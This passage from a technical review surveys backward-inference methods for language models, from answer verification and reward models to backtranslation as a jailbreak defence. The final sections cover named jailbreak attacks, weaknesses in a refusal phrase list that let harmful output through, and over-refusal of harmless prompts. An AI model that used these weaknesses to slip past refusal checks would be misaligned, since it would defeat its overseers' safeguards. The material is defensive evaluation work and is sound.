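The egg problem is easy to check if the 50 stays in place, because the model only has to confirm that nine boxes are enough and eight are not. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and combines it with a forward check of the reasoning. Its backward step is backward only in that it starts from the answer, without hiding or reconstructing anything.

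1. The backward check lists conditions that the answer must meet and tests them, for instance by substituting the answer into an equation.
2. The forward check lists the main claims in the solution and looks for the first one that doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier claims. It also checks that the solution covers everything the problem asks for.
3. If either check fails, the system revises the solution or, if the check itself was faulty, the check. A revised solution has to pass both checks again.
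4. The system accepts a solution once the same version has passed both checks. It runs at most four checks in total, then returns the latest version.

Both checks can use software for exact algebra and logic. Each can also catch errors the other misses. If a problem asks for every number whose square is 9, the answer "3" passes the backward check, but the forward check should show that −3 is missing.

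Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems. The table shows the percentage solved. "Thinking" marks the settings in which the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | First answer | Backward check only | Forward check only | BiVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.1 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking | 88.8 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
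| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.8 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.9 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking | 50.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 37.6 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 45.9 |
| Average | 45.6 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 |

Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, was the best existing method in the comparison, averaging 52.2%. BiVerify's largest lead over the existing methods was 31.2 points, on GPT-5.4 mini without thinking, where it scored 70.6%. The forward check alone also scored 70.6% there, so the backward check added nothing to that lead.

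Adding the backward check to the forward one raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average. Across all seven settings, the models' first answers were wrong in 647 cases. The forward check alone corrected 210 of these, and BiVerify corrected 261. Each method also made 22 of the 543 initially correct answers wrong.

Within BiVerify, the backward checks made a net 199 corrections and the forward checks made 40. The backward check always goes first and gets the first chance at every error, so its higher count doesn't show that it is stronger. On its own, it corrected 119 wrong answers, far fewer than the forward check.

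Like FOBAR, BiVerify helped little when the model was already good. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 88.8% of the problems in thinking mode, with or without BiVerify. BiVerify is also slow. With the same model in non-thinking mode, checking and correcting took an average of 28 model calls and about seven minutes per problem.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

An inverse reasoning model takes both the query and the answer, and estimates how likely the reasoning between them is. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, uses this estimate to choose among sampled solutions. If C is the written reasoning, the score is roughly

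log p(C|Q, A) / (length of C)

and the inverse model computes it in a single pass, without generating any text. Yin and colleagues also score mathematical solutions backwards, but by how well a solution leads back to the problem.

Korman first trained the inverse model to reproduce reasoning that had led to right answers. It tended to ignore the answer it received, so Korman added a second training loss:

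max(m − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

Here ℓ₊ is the average log-probability per token that the inverse model gives to reasoning that ended in a right answer, and ℓ₋ is the same average for reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. With m = 1, the loss is zero only when ℓ₊ is at least 1 higher than ℓ₋.

This second loss is probably essential, because an exact inversion wouldn't favour the truth. By Bayes' theorem,

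p(C|Q, A) = p(C|Q) · p(A|Q, C) / p(A|Q)

so the score falls as the answer becomes more common. Suppose two pieces of reasoning are equally likely and each leads with certainty to its own answer. If 60% of samples give one answer and 40% give the other, the reasoning behind the rarer answer scores higher, whether or not it is right. The inverse model needs examples of right and wrong answers to learn the difference, which makes it closer to a trained judge than to a match test.

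Korman tested the method with one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. The model produced 32 solutions to each problem. The table shows how often, in percent, each method chose a correct solution. It covers only problems with at least one correct and one wrong solution.

| Problems | Countdown: majority vote | Countdown: inverse model | GSM8K: majority vote | GSM8K: inverse model |
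|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.3 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| Most solutions wrong | 38.8 | 92.9 | 19.3 | 38.3 |
| Most solutions right | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 92.7 |

The result on Countdown is impressive but not very useful, because a calculator can check the answers perfectly. Each answer is an arithmetic expression, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 for a target of 24. An expression also reveals much more about the reasoning than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem.

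GSM8K is the more realistic test, and the overall difference there could be due to chance. The inverse model chose correctly on about 27 more problems than the majority vote when most solutions were wrong, but on about 23 fewer when most were right. Using the inverse model only when most solutions are wrong would help, but identifying those problems requires the right answers.

The inverse model has one practical advantage over voting. It can judge a single solution, so a system can stop sampling as soon as one scores high enough. On GSM8K, this gave 74.7% accuracy after about two samples per problem, compared with 69.4% for a vote that could also stop early.

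### Reasoning that doesn't explain the answer

Trace inversion and inverse reasoning models both rely on what the model writes before its answer. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge research showing that this written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. A model could settle on an answer early and then write plausible steps towards it. If those steps address the user's question, trace inversion would find no mismatch.

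Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the model's answer clearly doesn't follow from its reasoning. The answer to the original problem was 20, and the answer to the reversed one was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but then stated that a number of feet can't be negative, wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20, and answered 20. They suspect that the model had memorised the original answer, but they can't confirm this without the training data.

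Trace inversion could easily miss this error, because most of the reasoning deals with the right problem. A forward check like BiVerify's should catch it at the last calculation, since 100 − 1 is 99. FOBAR doesn't use the reasoning. It would put the answer, 20, back into the problem, hide one of the original numbers and have the model solve for it. The model would probably fail unless it had memorised that number too.

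## Can the backward score rank answers and train models?

A match test needs a threshold to decide whether a single response is good enough. Ranking is easier because it only compares responses with each other. If a model has written 16 responses to one query, a program can compute the backward score p(Q|A) for each and keep the highest-scoring response. The popularity of the query doesn't affect the ranking, because it raises or lowers all 16 scores without changing their order. A program can also use the score as a reward in training, so that a model learns to write responses from which the query can be inferred.

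### Two ways to compute the score

To compute this score, the program gives a model the response followed by the original query and adds up the log-probabilities of the query's tokens, so it doesn't have to generate a query. Yerram and colleagues compared three kinds of these models, which they call time-reversed language models (TRLMs).

- TRLM-Fo is an ordinary model that reads text in the normal order. The program puts the response first, adds a phrase such as "is the answer to", and scores the query that follows.
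- TRLM-Ba is the reverse-trained model. It reads the reversed response and then scores the reversed query.
- TRLM-FoBa alternates between normal and reversed text in training, and can score in either way.

All three models follow the training recipe of a model in Google's PaLM 2 family, so differences between them should come mainly from the direction in which they read text.

### What a temperature can't do

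It would be simpler to rank responses by the probability that the model gave them in the first place. Yerram and colleagues show why this adds little. Suppose a developer adjusts a model to earn the highest average reward while limiting how far its distribution of responses may move from the original. If the reward is the model's own log p(A|Q), the best new distribution is proportional to

p(A|Q)^(1+α)

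where α depends on the limit. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1+α) for whole responses. It strengthens the model's existing preferences and never changes their order. If the reward is log p(Q|A) instead, the best distribution is proportional to

p(A|Q) · p(Q|A)^α

and the order can change.

In the earlier example with three questions about Australian cities, a worse model might answer the capital query with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%. With α = 1, the first formula raises the share of "Sydney" to 69%. The backward scores are 0.24 for "Sydney" and 0.95 for "Canberra", so the second formula raises the share of "Canberra" to 73%.

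Bayes' theorem explains the improvement. If the backward model inverted the forward one exactly, the second formula would be proportional to p(A|Q)^(1+α) / p(A)^α. This lowers the temperature and penalizes responses that are common across all queries. "Sydney" ranks lower because it also answers the other two questions. An exact backward score adds no other information about which answer is true, although a separately trained backward model may contain information that the forward model lacks.

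The proof that a backward score can remove every false answer uses this second formula. The proof's assumptions rule out one-word answers and any two questions that differ by one token but share an answer, such as "What was the capital of Australia in 1990?" and "What was the capital of Australia in 1991?"

### Rankings by time-reversed models

The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied requests. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model now retired, wrote 16 responses to each request, and each ranking method chose one. A version of GPT-4 then compared the chosen response with its own. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the chosen response won, corrected for GPT-4's preference for longer text. The last column gives results for the same test with responses by Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the same period.

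| Ranking method | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|
| TRLM-Ba | 32.44 | 31.84 |
| TRLM-FoBa, reading backwards | 31.18 | 32.58 |
| TRLM-FoBa, reading forwards | 30.55 | 29.43 |
| TRLM-Fo | 29.19 | 31.95 |
| The writer's own forward probability | 27.05 | 30.74 |
| Forward probability from a separate model | 24.27 | 28.67 |

The often-quoted 5% gain is TRLM-Ba's 5.4-point lead over Gemini's own forward probability. On Mixtral's responses, the lead shrank to 1.1 points, and the ordinary model with a prompt did as well as the reverse-trained one. The benefit of training a model from scratch on reversed text is therefore uncertain. The comparison also left out two obvious alternatives, a model prompted to judge the responses and a reward model trained on human preferences.

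The direction of scoring made a far larger difference in document retrieval. On NF-Corpus, a set of medical searches, TRLM-Fo scored each question given a document and reached 48.1 out of 100 on NDCG, which measures how near the top a ranking places the relevant documents. A forward model that scored each document given the question reached 3.9. A reverse-trained model that also scored documents given the question reached 4.0, so reading backwards didn't help when the model scored the document instead of the question.

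The likely reason is that p(Q|document) is always the probability of the same short question, while p(document|Q) is the probability of a different text for each document. A document full of rare medical terms gets a low p(document|Q) whatever the question. The same argument favours the backward score for ranking responses, though responses to one query usually resemble each other more than documents do.

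### LEDOM and its reverse reward

Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM, an open reverse-trained model, in sizes of 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, and trained forward models of the same sizes on the same data. The larger LEDOM answered 39.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly, against 57.3% for the forward model of the same size, and its training loss stayed higher. The researchers' explanation is that text usually gives more clues to what comes next than to what came before.

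They don't use LEDOM to answer questions, however. An ordinary model writes the candidates, and LEDOM contributes the backward part of a combined score called the reverse reward:

p(A|Q)^(1−λ) · p(Q|A)^λ

Its logarithm is the formula that dialogue researchers used in 2015 to discourage the reply "I don't know". If the two models were exact inverses, the formula would equal log p(A|Q) − λ log p(A) plus a constant that is the same for every candidate answer.

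Yin and colleagues prove that a hallucinated response gets a lower combined score than a correct one, for any λ above zero, under two conditions: the responses have about the same forward probability, and the query is less probable given the hallucinated response. The proof takes one line because the forward parts cancel.

The first condition often fails, since models can be confident in false answers. With λ = 0.5, a false response with 100 times the forward probability of the true one still ranks higher unless the true one's backward score is more than 100 times as high. The second condition is what a user of the method would want proved. For exact inverses with equal forward probabilities, it holds only when the false response is more common than the true one across all queries. This is the case for "Sydney" but not for an invention tied to one query, such as "Melbourne" in the earlier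 example.

Yin and colleagues support the second condition with a problem from GSM8K. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute, but 40% of the way through, her computer restarts for 20 minutes and she has to start again from the beginning. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. The forward model's top-ranked solution resumed the download where it had stopped, added a second restart and got 140. The reverse reward selected a solution that started the download over. This makes sense, because LEDOM should assign a lower probability to that condition in the problem when the solution never starts over.

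For the main experiments, the researchers first trained LEDOM further on 100,000 mathematical examples. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved when it wrote one solution at temperature 0 ("single") and when the researchers used the reverse reward to choose among several sampled solutions ("chosen").

| Model | MATH-500: single | Chosen | GSM8K: single | Chosen | AIME 2024: single | Chosen | AMC 2023: single | Chosen |
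|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 42.0 | 43.6 | 81.8 | 84.1 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath 7B | 78.0 | 80.8 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| OpenMath2 8B | 64.0 | 65.0 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The reverse reward never did worse than the single solution, but the most striking gains are on very small tests. AIME has 30 problems, so the gains there are one or two problems per model. The 15-point gain on AMC is six problems out of 40.

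It is also hard to tell how much the backward score contributed. The other baseline picked a sample at random. The paper doesn't compare against a majority vote or against ranking by forward probability alone, which would have isolated the effect of LEDOM. The number of samples is unclear too, because the paper gives 64 with the results and 4 in an appendix.

The score can also be used while the model is writing a solution, to choose which partial solutions to keep after each step. With OpenMath2, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 91.0% to 91.8% but lowered it on AIME from 16.7% to 6.7%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the method discarded sound solutions too early. That seems plausible, because the first steps of a long solution may use only a few of the problem's conditions, which makes the whole problem hard to infer from them.

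### FLIP: a reward from small models

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When no program can check the responses, as with essays or advice, developers often prompt a large model to judge them. Small models cost less to run but judge badly. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) give a small model an easier task. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who devised the refusal test.) The method, FLIP, has three steps.

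1. A small model reads only the response and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it.
2. A program removes capitals, punctuation and articles from both the real and the reconstructed instruction.
3. The reward is the F1 score of their words, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both.

Suppose the query is "Which actors played in *Casablanca*?" and the reconstruction is "Which actors played in *The Maltese Falcon*?" Ignoring "The", the query has five words, the reconstruction has six, and they share four, so the reward is 8/11, or 0.73, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

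Comparing word overlap worked better here than comparing embeddings, whereas researchers found the opposite for round-trip translation. With four Qwen3 models doing the backward step, word-overlap F1 led to the right choice in 37.4% of cases, against 36.1% and 27.7% for two embedding measures. Wang and colleagues point out that instructions are short and that changing one name can alter them completely, while the embeddings of "New York City" and "Los Angeles" are similar.

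In the main test, RewardBench 2, a reward model picks the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared FLIP with three ways of prompting the same models to judge. They counted outputs without a readable verdict as errors, but also reported accuracy with those outputs excluded. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the best of the three judging methods in each row.

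| Type of request | Judging, all outputs | FLIP, all outputs | Judging, readable outputs | FLIP, readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 61.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0 | 23.3 | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 39.8 |

FLIP is very good at detecting off-topic responses. On factual accuracy it is barely better than guessing, evidently because most factual errors leave the topic unchanged, and most of its lead over the judges comes from the judges' unreadable outputs. It does catch some false answers. When a response named the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the model inferred a question about China, much as "Sydney" leads to a question about Australia's largest city.

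FLIP is less useful with larger models. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, the best judging method scored 32.9% on factual accuracy against FLIP's 27.9%, and 36.1% on mathematics against 26.3%, although FLIP kept a wide lead on staying on topic. Reward models trained on human and model preferences do better still. Three with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters scored 58% to 66% on factual accuracy, under slightly more generous scoring rules. FLIP is most useful where nobody has collected such preferences.

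The backward score also worked as a training signal. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 12,000 real user requests, with rewards from a small Qwen3 model. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the OLMo model's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 using FLIP and to 63.5 using direct judging. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the averages were 64.9 using FLIP and 64.1 using direct judging. The benchmarks covered reasoning, science and mathematics as well as following instructions, so the reward taught the model more than staying on topic.

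### When the response repeats the query

The main objection to all these scores is leakage. If a response restates the query, the query is easy to reconstruct, whether or not the rest of the response is true.

The Australian example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers the capital query with the full sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" 30% of the time, and answers each of the other two questions with that sentence only 0.1% of the time. The sentence's backward score is 0.3 / 0.302 = 0.993. The bare answer "Sydney" scored 0.14 when the model gave it equally often. The bare answer "Canberra" scored 0.97, so a program that ranks by the backward score alone would place the false sentence above it.

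Blanking out the repeated words would leave "Sydney" and restore the low score. This is much harder in a longer response, because the program can't easily distinguish words that merely repeat the query from words that are necessary to the answer. An essay on the causes of the French Revolution, for example, has to mention the French Revolution.

Wang and colleagues argue from three tests that leakage has little effect on FLIP. In the first, they scored responses by their word overlap with the instruction, which rewards pure repetition. Using this score to choose among 16 responses lowered accuracy on a set of math problems from 23.7% to 22.3%, while using FLIP raised it to 27.1%, so FLIP must respond to something besides repetition.

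Second, they inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a bad response. This made FLIP less accurate, but it was still more accurate than judges faced with inserted text such as an order to give the response the highest score. Third, they checked whether training with FLIP teaches a model to repeat its instructions. After training, the share of responses that copied the whole instruction fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that copied part of it fell from 29.3% to 20.3%. The share that paraphrased it barely changed, from 34.3% to 35.3%.

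The third result is reassuring about training, at least over the length of this run. But it shows that repetition is common, while the paper describes it as relatively rare. None of the tests separates true responses that repeat the query from false ones, the comparison that matters for detecting hallucinations.

Another method treats a high backward score as a possible sign of copying. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt with several solved examples and scores each candidate by how likely it is given those examples. It then subtracts a penalty if the candidate makes the most similar example's answer easier to predict. A large penalty suggests that the candidate has copied the example's surface pattern. Over seven sets of tasks, choosing among five candidates this way gave 8.2% higher accuracy, in relative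 terms, than choosing at random. The method reconstructs the examples' answers, not the user's query, so it wouldn't catch an answer that repeats the query.

### Masking the clues in a search

A search agent is a model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and searches again until it can answer. Developers usually train such agents on questions with known answers. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards searches from which a model can rebuild the question, so it doesn't need the answers. Search queries often copy the user's words, so the method had to address leakage directly.

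1. The agent works on a question, and the program records its search queries, the results and the final response.
2. The program deletes the final response, which often restates the question.
3. It replaces names in the search queries with labels such as "person" or "location". The search results stay as they are.
4. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tries to rebuild the question from this record. Its instructions are to use only facts in the results, and to return "N/A" if they don't identify the masked names.
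5. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the real and the rebuilt question. The agent makes five attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the five.

In one example, the question is which scientist lived longer, George Adomian or Edward Keonjian. The agent's first search repeats the question, and masking replaces the names with "person 1" and "person 2". The results give Keonjian's dates as 1909 to 1999, and a second search gives Adomian's as 1922 to 1996. The rebuilding model can now fill in both names, so the search earns a high reward. If the results had been about somebody else, the model couldn't have filled in the names.

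The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven sets of questions.

| Agent | Prompted to search, no training | Best rival trained without answers | Trained with known answers | Cycle-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.4 | 57.9 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7 | 62.4 | 64.9 | 66.2 |

The backward reward worked about as well as a reward based on the correct answers, which is the strongest result so far for the backward step as a training signal. On research tasks that require a long report, the two smaller agents did better with the backward reward.

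An and colleagues then varied what the rebuilding model could see while training the Qwen2.5 agent.

| What the rebuilding model sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search queries, results and final response | 56.1 |
| Search queries and results | 54.5 |
| Results only | 58.4 |
| Masked search queries and results | 60.6 |

Masking the names added about six points. Removing the search queries altogether helped less, probably because even a masked query shows what the agent was trying to find out. Adding the final response raised accuracy from 54.5% to 56.1%, though it should have lowered accuracy if the response were only a source of leakage. Either the final response also carries useful evidence or differences of this size are partly chance.

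### What masking leaves unsolved

The masked queries still reveal much of the question. In the example, the first search keeps every word of the question except the two names, and any page that mentions both men supplies those. Only the instruction to return "N/A" when the evidence is thin prevents a poor search from earning a high reward. The masking also removes only names, so a search for an Australian city with a population of about 225,000 loses "Australian" but keeps the number, which may be the most distinctive part of the question.

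A rebuilt question shows what the agent looked for, but the results may still be wrong. If a web page wrongly gave Adomian's year of death as 2006, the two names and the comparison would be just as easy to recover, and the search would get the same reward.

The reward also doesn't depend on the agent's final answer, because the program deletes that answer before computing the score. Keonjian lived to about 90 and Adomian to 74, but an agent that found the right dates and then named Adomian would score as well as one that named Keonjian. In the experiments, better searches led to more correct answers, so the reward works on average for training agents, but users can't use it to check whether a particular answer is true.

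## Can the request behind a response be recovered well enough to stop a jailbreak?

A refusal test can work with a less accurate reconstruction than a match test needs. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the harmful request was for a plan to steal from a charity, and the backward step returned "Steal from a high-value target." The reconstruction left out both the plan and the charity, but GPT-3.5 still refused it, so the system withheld the response.

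### Backtranslation, step by step

Wang and colleagues call their defence backtranslation. It uses the target model being protected and a backward model, which can be smaller and cheaper.

1. The target model answers the user's query, Q. If its response, A, is already a refusal, the system returns a fixed refusal message and stops.
2. The backward model reads A, without seeing Q, and guesses the user's request. Its instructions are to give the most harmful request if several are possible.
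3. The program checks whether the reconstructed query, Q′, could plausibly have led to A. If not, it discards Q′ and releases A.
4. The target model answers Q′ as if a user had entered it.
5. If the target model refuses Q′, the system returns the fixed refusal message. Otherwise it releases A.

The user never sees Q′ or the model's answer to it, so a harmless query gets either the response it would have got anyway or a refusal. The refusal message is the same in steps 1 and 5, so an attacker learns nothing useful from it.

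The program counts a text as a refusal if any of 28 phrases appears anywhere in it. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal". If a user asks which company made ChatGPT, the correct answer counts as a refusal in step 1, before the backward step runs. The program can also miss real refusals. The list contains "I can't assist" but not "I can't help", so if a model replies "I can't help with that" to Q′, the program doesn't count this as a refusal and the harmful response goes out.

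### Why the defence starts from the response

Many defences change the prompt before the model answers it. Paraphrasing has another model reword the prompt, while SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and refuses if the model refuses most of them. Both start from the attacker's text, and a faithful paraphrase can preserve whatever made the prompt work. In the charity example, GPT-3.5 still wrote a harmful plan from the paraphrased prompt.

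Backtranslation starts from the response because attackers have less control over it than over the prompt. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the response to infer what the user wants, but it matches parts of the prompt with similar parts of the response instead of reconstructing the query. Attackers can still influence the response through the prompt, and backtranslation has only the response to work from.

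### Discarding bad reconstructions

Step 3 is the likelihood filter described earlier. Suppose a user asks how to sharpen kitchen knives, and the backward model infers the question "How do I make a weapon?" The target model should assign the response a low probability given that question, because advice on whetstones and bread knives is an unlikely answer to it.

The filter averages over the first 150 tokens of A, and its threshold of −2 corresponds to a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%, per token. It therefore discards Q′ only if the tokens are quite surprising on average. Once a response has mentioned whetstones and blades, much of what follows is predictable from the earlier words, whatever the question was. As explained earlier, averaging protects correct reconstructions of harmful requests, but for the same reason it keeps some wrong ones.

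The filter can also let a harmful response through if the backward step garbles the request badly enough, and it needs the target model's token probabilities. Wang and colleagues didn't have these for GPT-3.5, so they tested that model without the filter, though OpenAI could have used it.

### Results on the original models

The researchers used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and three target models that are now obsolete: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. Vicuna, which had the weakest safety training, also served as the backward model for all three.

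The test prompts came from four published jailbreak methods, GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and PAP. For the first three, a defence failed only if GPT-4 rated the response 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. The rule for PAP was much stricter, and any rating above 1 on a five-point scale counted as a failure. The table gives defence success rates in percent. "Self-rating" means the target model rated the harmfulness of its own response.

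| Attack | Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Self-rating | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| GCG | Llama 2 | 66 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 8 | 92 | 84 | 30 | 98 |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 36 | 70 | 78 | 66 | 88 |
| PAIR | Llama 2 | 64 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 98 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 | 76 | 80 | 32 | 94 |
| PAIR, run against the defended model | GPT-3.5 | 36 | 28 | 64 | 46 | 76 |
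| PAIR, run against the defended model | Llama 2 | 64 | 82 | 54 | 68 | 94 |
| PAIR, run against the defended model | Vicuna | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 56 |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 | 64 | 64 | 72 | 96 | 98 |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 4 | 24 | 30 | 12 | 96 |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 20 | 38 | 30 | 70 |

Backtranslation came first or tied for first in 12 of the 13 rows. Its most striking result was for Vicuna under PAIR, where it raised the defence success rate from 8% to 94% over 50 attempts. Attackers do much better when they can test their prompts against the complete defended system. When PAIR ran that way, Vicuna's rate with backtranslation fell to 56%, compared with 2% to 6% for the other defences in the table.

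With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The paper reports both 96% and 92% for Vicuna under AutoDAN with the same backward model. The 56% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 69%. The large gaps on Vicuna are much larger than this noise.

The comparison with self-rating is the best evidence that the backward step helps. Vicuna and Llama 2 rated most harmless material as unethical or illegal, so the researchers had to flag only material with the maximum rating of 10, and Vicuna then missed most attacks. Yet Vicuna usually refused the reconstructed query. Its training had covered refusing harmful requests, which it did fairly well despite being a poor judge of harmful text.

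A much simpler defence sometimes worked better than backtranslation. Putting one example of a refused request in the prompt gave GPT-3.5 a defence success rate of 98% under PAIR and 90% under PAP, compared with 88% and 70% for backtranslation. The same defence was much less reliable on Vicuna, where its success rate was only 22% under AutoDAN and 12% when PAIR ran against the defended model. A developer could use both defences, because the example is added to the prompt and backtranslation works on the response.

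The choice of backward model made little difference. With Vicuna as the target, defence success rates ranged from 92% to 98% across three attacks, whether the backward model was GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or Vicuna itself. But in InterrogateLLM's film and book tests, a stronger backward model often helped a lot, probably because checking for a match with the original query requires a more precise reconstruction.

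### What happens to harmless queries

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary use by running 80 harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality, and having GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Vicuna's average fell from 6.80 to 6.34 with backtranslation. Without the likelihood filter, it fell to 6.11, so the filter prevented about a third of the loss. The stricter threshold of −1, which weakened the defence, raised the average only slightly, to 6.40.

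The defence never edits an answer, so apart from chance the whole 0.46 drop must come from refusals. If a refusal gets a rating of about 1, it scores 5.8 points below an average answer. The drop then corresponds to refusing about 8% of the harmless prompts, or 6 of the 80. Without the filter it would be about 12%. The same calculation gives only 1–2% for GPT-3.5, whose average fell from 8.71 to 8.60, and for Llama 2, whose average fell from 7.36 to 7.26.

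It isn't clear why Vicuna lost so much more than the others. GPT-3.5 also had no likelihood filter, yet it lost only 0.11 points. The phrase list may be part of the reason, if Vicuna uses phrases such as "As an AI" more often in good answers. A filter on Q′ can't prevent false alarms of this kind that occur in step 1.

SmoothLLM lowered quality much more than backtranslation did, by 0.91 to 1.55 points, because its final answer comes from a prompt full of random errors. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.11 to 0.28 points. On Vicuna, paraphrasing lowered quality less than backtranslation did, but it also stopped fewer attacks.

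### Tests on later models

The most detailed independent test of backtranslation comes from a paper proposing a rival defence, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the Zhao and colleagues who reversed mathematics problems, ran the original backtranslation code on newer open models. They used the target model itself to infer the request from the response. They judged responses with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, so a response no longer had to be as harmful as possible to count as a failure.

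The defence raised the average defence success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 31.0% to 85.5% in a test using all 520 requests in AdvBench and seven attacks. On Mistral 7B, which has weaker safety training, the rate rose from 12.3% to 75.1%. Rates for individual attacks ranged from 66.9% to 97.3% on Qwen and from 59.4% to 83.8% on Mistral. These figures are lower than most of the original ones for attacks on undefended models, but the attacks are newer and the judge is different.

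They then tested five models on a smaller set of requests with four of the attacks. The table shows average defence success rates in percent. The "attacks stopped" column is the share of otherwise successful attacks that backtranslation blocked, calculated as the increase in the defence success rate divided by the largest possible increase. The last column counts the harmless XSTest prompts that the defence refused. These prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how best to steal a car in a video game.

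| Target model | No defence | Backtranslation | Range over the four attacks | Attacks stopped | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 | 74.8 | 50–89 | 72 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.8 | 73.8 | 56–81 | 70 | 57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.0 | 68.0 | 25–86 | 60 | 40 |
| GLM-4 9B | 19.3 | 51.8 | 33–80 | 40 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 48.5 | 21–85 | 18 | 15 |

By the same measure, backtranslation stopped 93% of the successful PAIR attacks on Vicuna in the original study. It stopped a much smaller share on each of the five newer models, and barely helped on Llama 3.1.

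Llama 3.1 also refused the fewest harmless prompts, so the check seems to have flagged few prompts of any kind. That would happen if the program missed many of the model's refusals because their wording wasn't on the phrase list. It would also happen if Llama 3.1 wrote milder reconstructions than the other models, although the older Llama 2 had worked well as a backward model. The reconstructed queries would help show which explanation is right, but Zhao and colleagues don't report them.

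XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts. If the researchers used all of them, the false alarm rate was between 6% and 23%, far above what MT-Bench suggests for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The two results are compatible because few MT-Bench prompts sound dangerous. Given an answer about stealing cars in a game, the backward model can easily reconstruct a request that leaves out the game, especially when it is told to give the most harmful request.

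The defence's effect on ordinary tasks again depended on the model. Qwen2.5 solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems with or without it, while Mistral fell from 49% to 44%. On 800 general instructions, with responses rated from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5's score fell by 0.16 points and Mistral's by 0.36.

### Does the model have to refuse the plain request?

Mistral gave safe responses to only 44.4% of the undisguised AdvBench requests, which makes it a good test of whether backtranslation needs a model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests. With backtranslation, the defence success rate on the same requests rose to 91.3%, even though the method should have struggled with those Mistral had not answered safely.

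One possible explanation is that the backward step produces a blunter request than the user's, because it is instructed to give the most harmful version. Mistral may then refuse the blunter request.

Some of backtranslation's success could also come from a simple word search, using the phrase list in step 1. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models sometimes add a warning after harmful content, and such a warning may well include listed words such as "illegal" or "unethical". Step 1 would then treat the entire response as a refusal and withhold it without using the backward step. Running step 1 alone would show how much of the success comes from the word search, but neither group reports doing so.

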